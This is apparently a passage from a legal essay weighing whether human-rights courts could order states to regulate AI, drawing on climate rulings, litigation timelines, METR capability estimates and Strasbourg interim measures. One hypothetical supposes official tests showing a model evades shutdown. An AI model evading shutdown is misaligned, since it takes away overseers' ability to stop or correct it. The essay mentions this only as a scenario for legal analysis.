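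No comparable study seems to have isolated the effect of climate rulings on national emissions. There have been few such rulings, and a pandemic, an energy crisis and new EU targets all affected emissions in the same years. Voigt, who has also negotiated for Norway at UN climate conferences, says the effect of litigation varies from case to case. She thinks court rulings have so far had no influence on the conferences.

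There has also been a backlash. In 2024, Switzerland's upper house considered a proposal to leave the Convention but rejected it. In the Netherlands, the parties that formed a government that year agreed to tighten the requirements for organisations that sue in the public interest. That could close the route that Urgenda used, which is also the most promising one for an association concerned about AI. An overly ambitious order may therefore make later cases harder to bring.

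### Years in court and the pace of AI

The climate cases took years, and so did two of the other cases that a claimant might cite:

| Case | First step | Judgment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Lawsuit, November 2013 | December 2019 | 6 years 1 month |
| *Neubauer* | First of the joined complaints, November 2018 | March 2021 | 2 years 4 months |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Request to the Swiss authorities, November 2016 | April 2024 | 7 years 4 months |
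| SyRI | Lawsuit, March 2018 | February 2020 | 1 year 11 months |
| Land of Fires | First application to Strasbourg, 2014 | January 2025 | More than 10 years |

*Neubauer* was quick because the complainants could go straight to the Constitutional Court. SyRI ended early because the government did not appeal.

METR, the nonprofit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, estimates the length of tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length grew about sixtyfold in 29 months, roughly the time *Neubauer* took. METR later corrected an error that had inflated the results for recent models by up to about a fifth, which hardly affects the comparison. The tasks are mostly in software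 and research, and the ability to complete longer ones does not directly imply greater danger.

Evidence about a particular model would therefore be out of date by the time of a final judgment, and a technical limit set by a judge might be too. A claimant would do better to challenge a lasting failure, such as the absence of any duty to report incidents, and to submit new evidence as the case proceeds. National courts can act faster than these cases did. Dutch judges can decide urgent requests in summary proceedings within weeks, although they are cautious about technical disputes that need expert evidence.

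### Interim measures in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights grants interim measures under Rule 39 of its rules only in exceptional circumstances, when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. The typical applicant is about to be deported to a country where they may be tortured or killed, and a judge can prevent the harm within hours by telling the state not to deport them. In *Mamatkulov and Askarov v Turkey* (2005), the Court held that a state that ignores an interim measure violates the Convention.

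The Court has occasionally used the rule to protect large numbers of people. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Court told Russia to refrain from attacking civilians, but Russia ignored the measure. Russia's own forces were already causing the danger.

A request to regulate AI fits the rule badly. A state can suspend a deportation overnight, but writing a statute, hiring inspectors and licensing developers takes much longer. The Court also usually decides these requests on a short written file without a hearing, which is a poor way to resolve a dispute among experts about AI. A claimant might ask for a halt instead, as the opponents of CERN's collider did, but would still have to show an imminent danger. A request would be most likely to succeed against a specific act by the state, such as a plan to connect a model to a power grid's controls the following week even though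 official tests had shown that the model evades shutdown.

### What a court could order about AI

The least intrusive order would give the claimant access to a court. *KlimaSeniorinnen* is the nearest precedent, since the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. A government could object that courts should not hear people who lost a political argument, which is roughly why the Swiss government opposes wider standing. The objection is weak if the claimant only wants officials to apply an existing law, but access to a court would achieve little where there is no AI law to apply. Results can also be slow. By early 2026 the Swiss association could list only one relevant Swiss court decision since the judgment, and that decision allowed a suit against a company to proceed.

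A court could go further and make the government disclose its assessment of the risks from AI. In *Guerra v Italy* (1998), people living about a kilometre from a chemical factory complained that the authorities had not told them about the danger or what to do in an accident. The European Court found a breach of Article 8. The government would object that ministers need confidential advice and must protect national security and companies' secrets. A judge could answer much of this by reading the documents in private and releasing a summary. If the government had never made an assessment, the order would at least make it admit that.

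A court could also require the state to assess the danger before it licenses an activity. The nearest precedent is the Norwegian oil case, *Greenpeace Nordic*, in which the judges required a proper assessment but left the decision on drilling to Norway. Such an order interferes only with the government's procedure. However, training an AI model generally needs no licence, and a judge who created a licensing requirement in order to attach an assessment to it would be making law. The duty could more easily apply to decisions the state already makes, such as funding a supercomputer, buying a model for public use or approving a data centre built for training.

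A more demanding order would require parliament to adopt a framework with thresholds, meaning test results or incidents that trigger specified restrictions. The closest example is *Neubauer*, in which the German judges required parliament to plan later emissions cuts but left the content of the plan to parliament. Opponents would say that whoever sets the thresholds decides how much risk the country must accept, and that only elected politicians should do that. A court could respect this objection by requiring parliament to choose the thresholds, explain them and review them regularly.

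British courts cannot make even that order, because the Human Rights Act 1998 expressly excludes a failure to introduce or pass legislation from the conduct they can declare unlawful. A British claimant would have to seek the finding in Strasbourg, and the government could then respond as Switzerland did. It might set a threshold so high that no existing or planned model reached it, then report that it had a framework. An independent body with access to the models could expose this, so the claimant should ask for such a monitor as well as thresholds, though the Swiss experience suggests that a government will resist the monitor more.

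The most intrusive order is a halt to development. The San Francisco plaintiffs want one against companies, but no rights court seems to have ordered a state to stop a whole technology. The closest precedent is probably the Turkish ruling behind *Taşkın* that annulled a gold mine's permit, but it concerned a single site, and the authorities disregarded it. If there were no permit to annul, the government would need new powers to stop a private AI company, and the judge would in effect be dictating a statute. The judges in *Kalkar* left it to parliament to decide for or against a whole technology. A halt would also take away the developers' freedom to work, though they might not be parties to the case.

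A court could more plausibly halt a state-run or state-funded project until an independent assessor has reviewed it. The German collider decision supports this, because it obliges the state to withdraw from research that might cause a catastrophe. The government could comply without a new law by suspending its own contract, and anyone could check whether it had done so.
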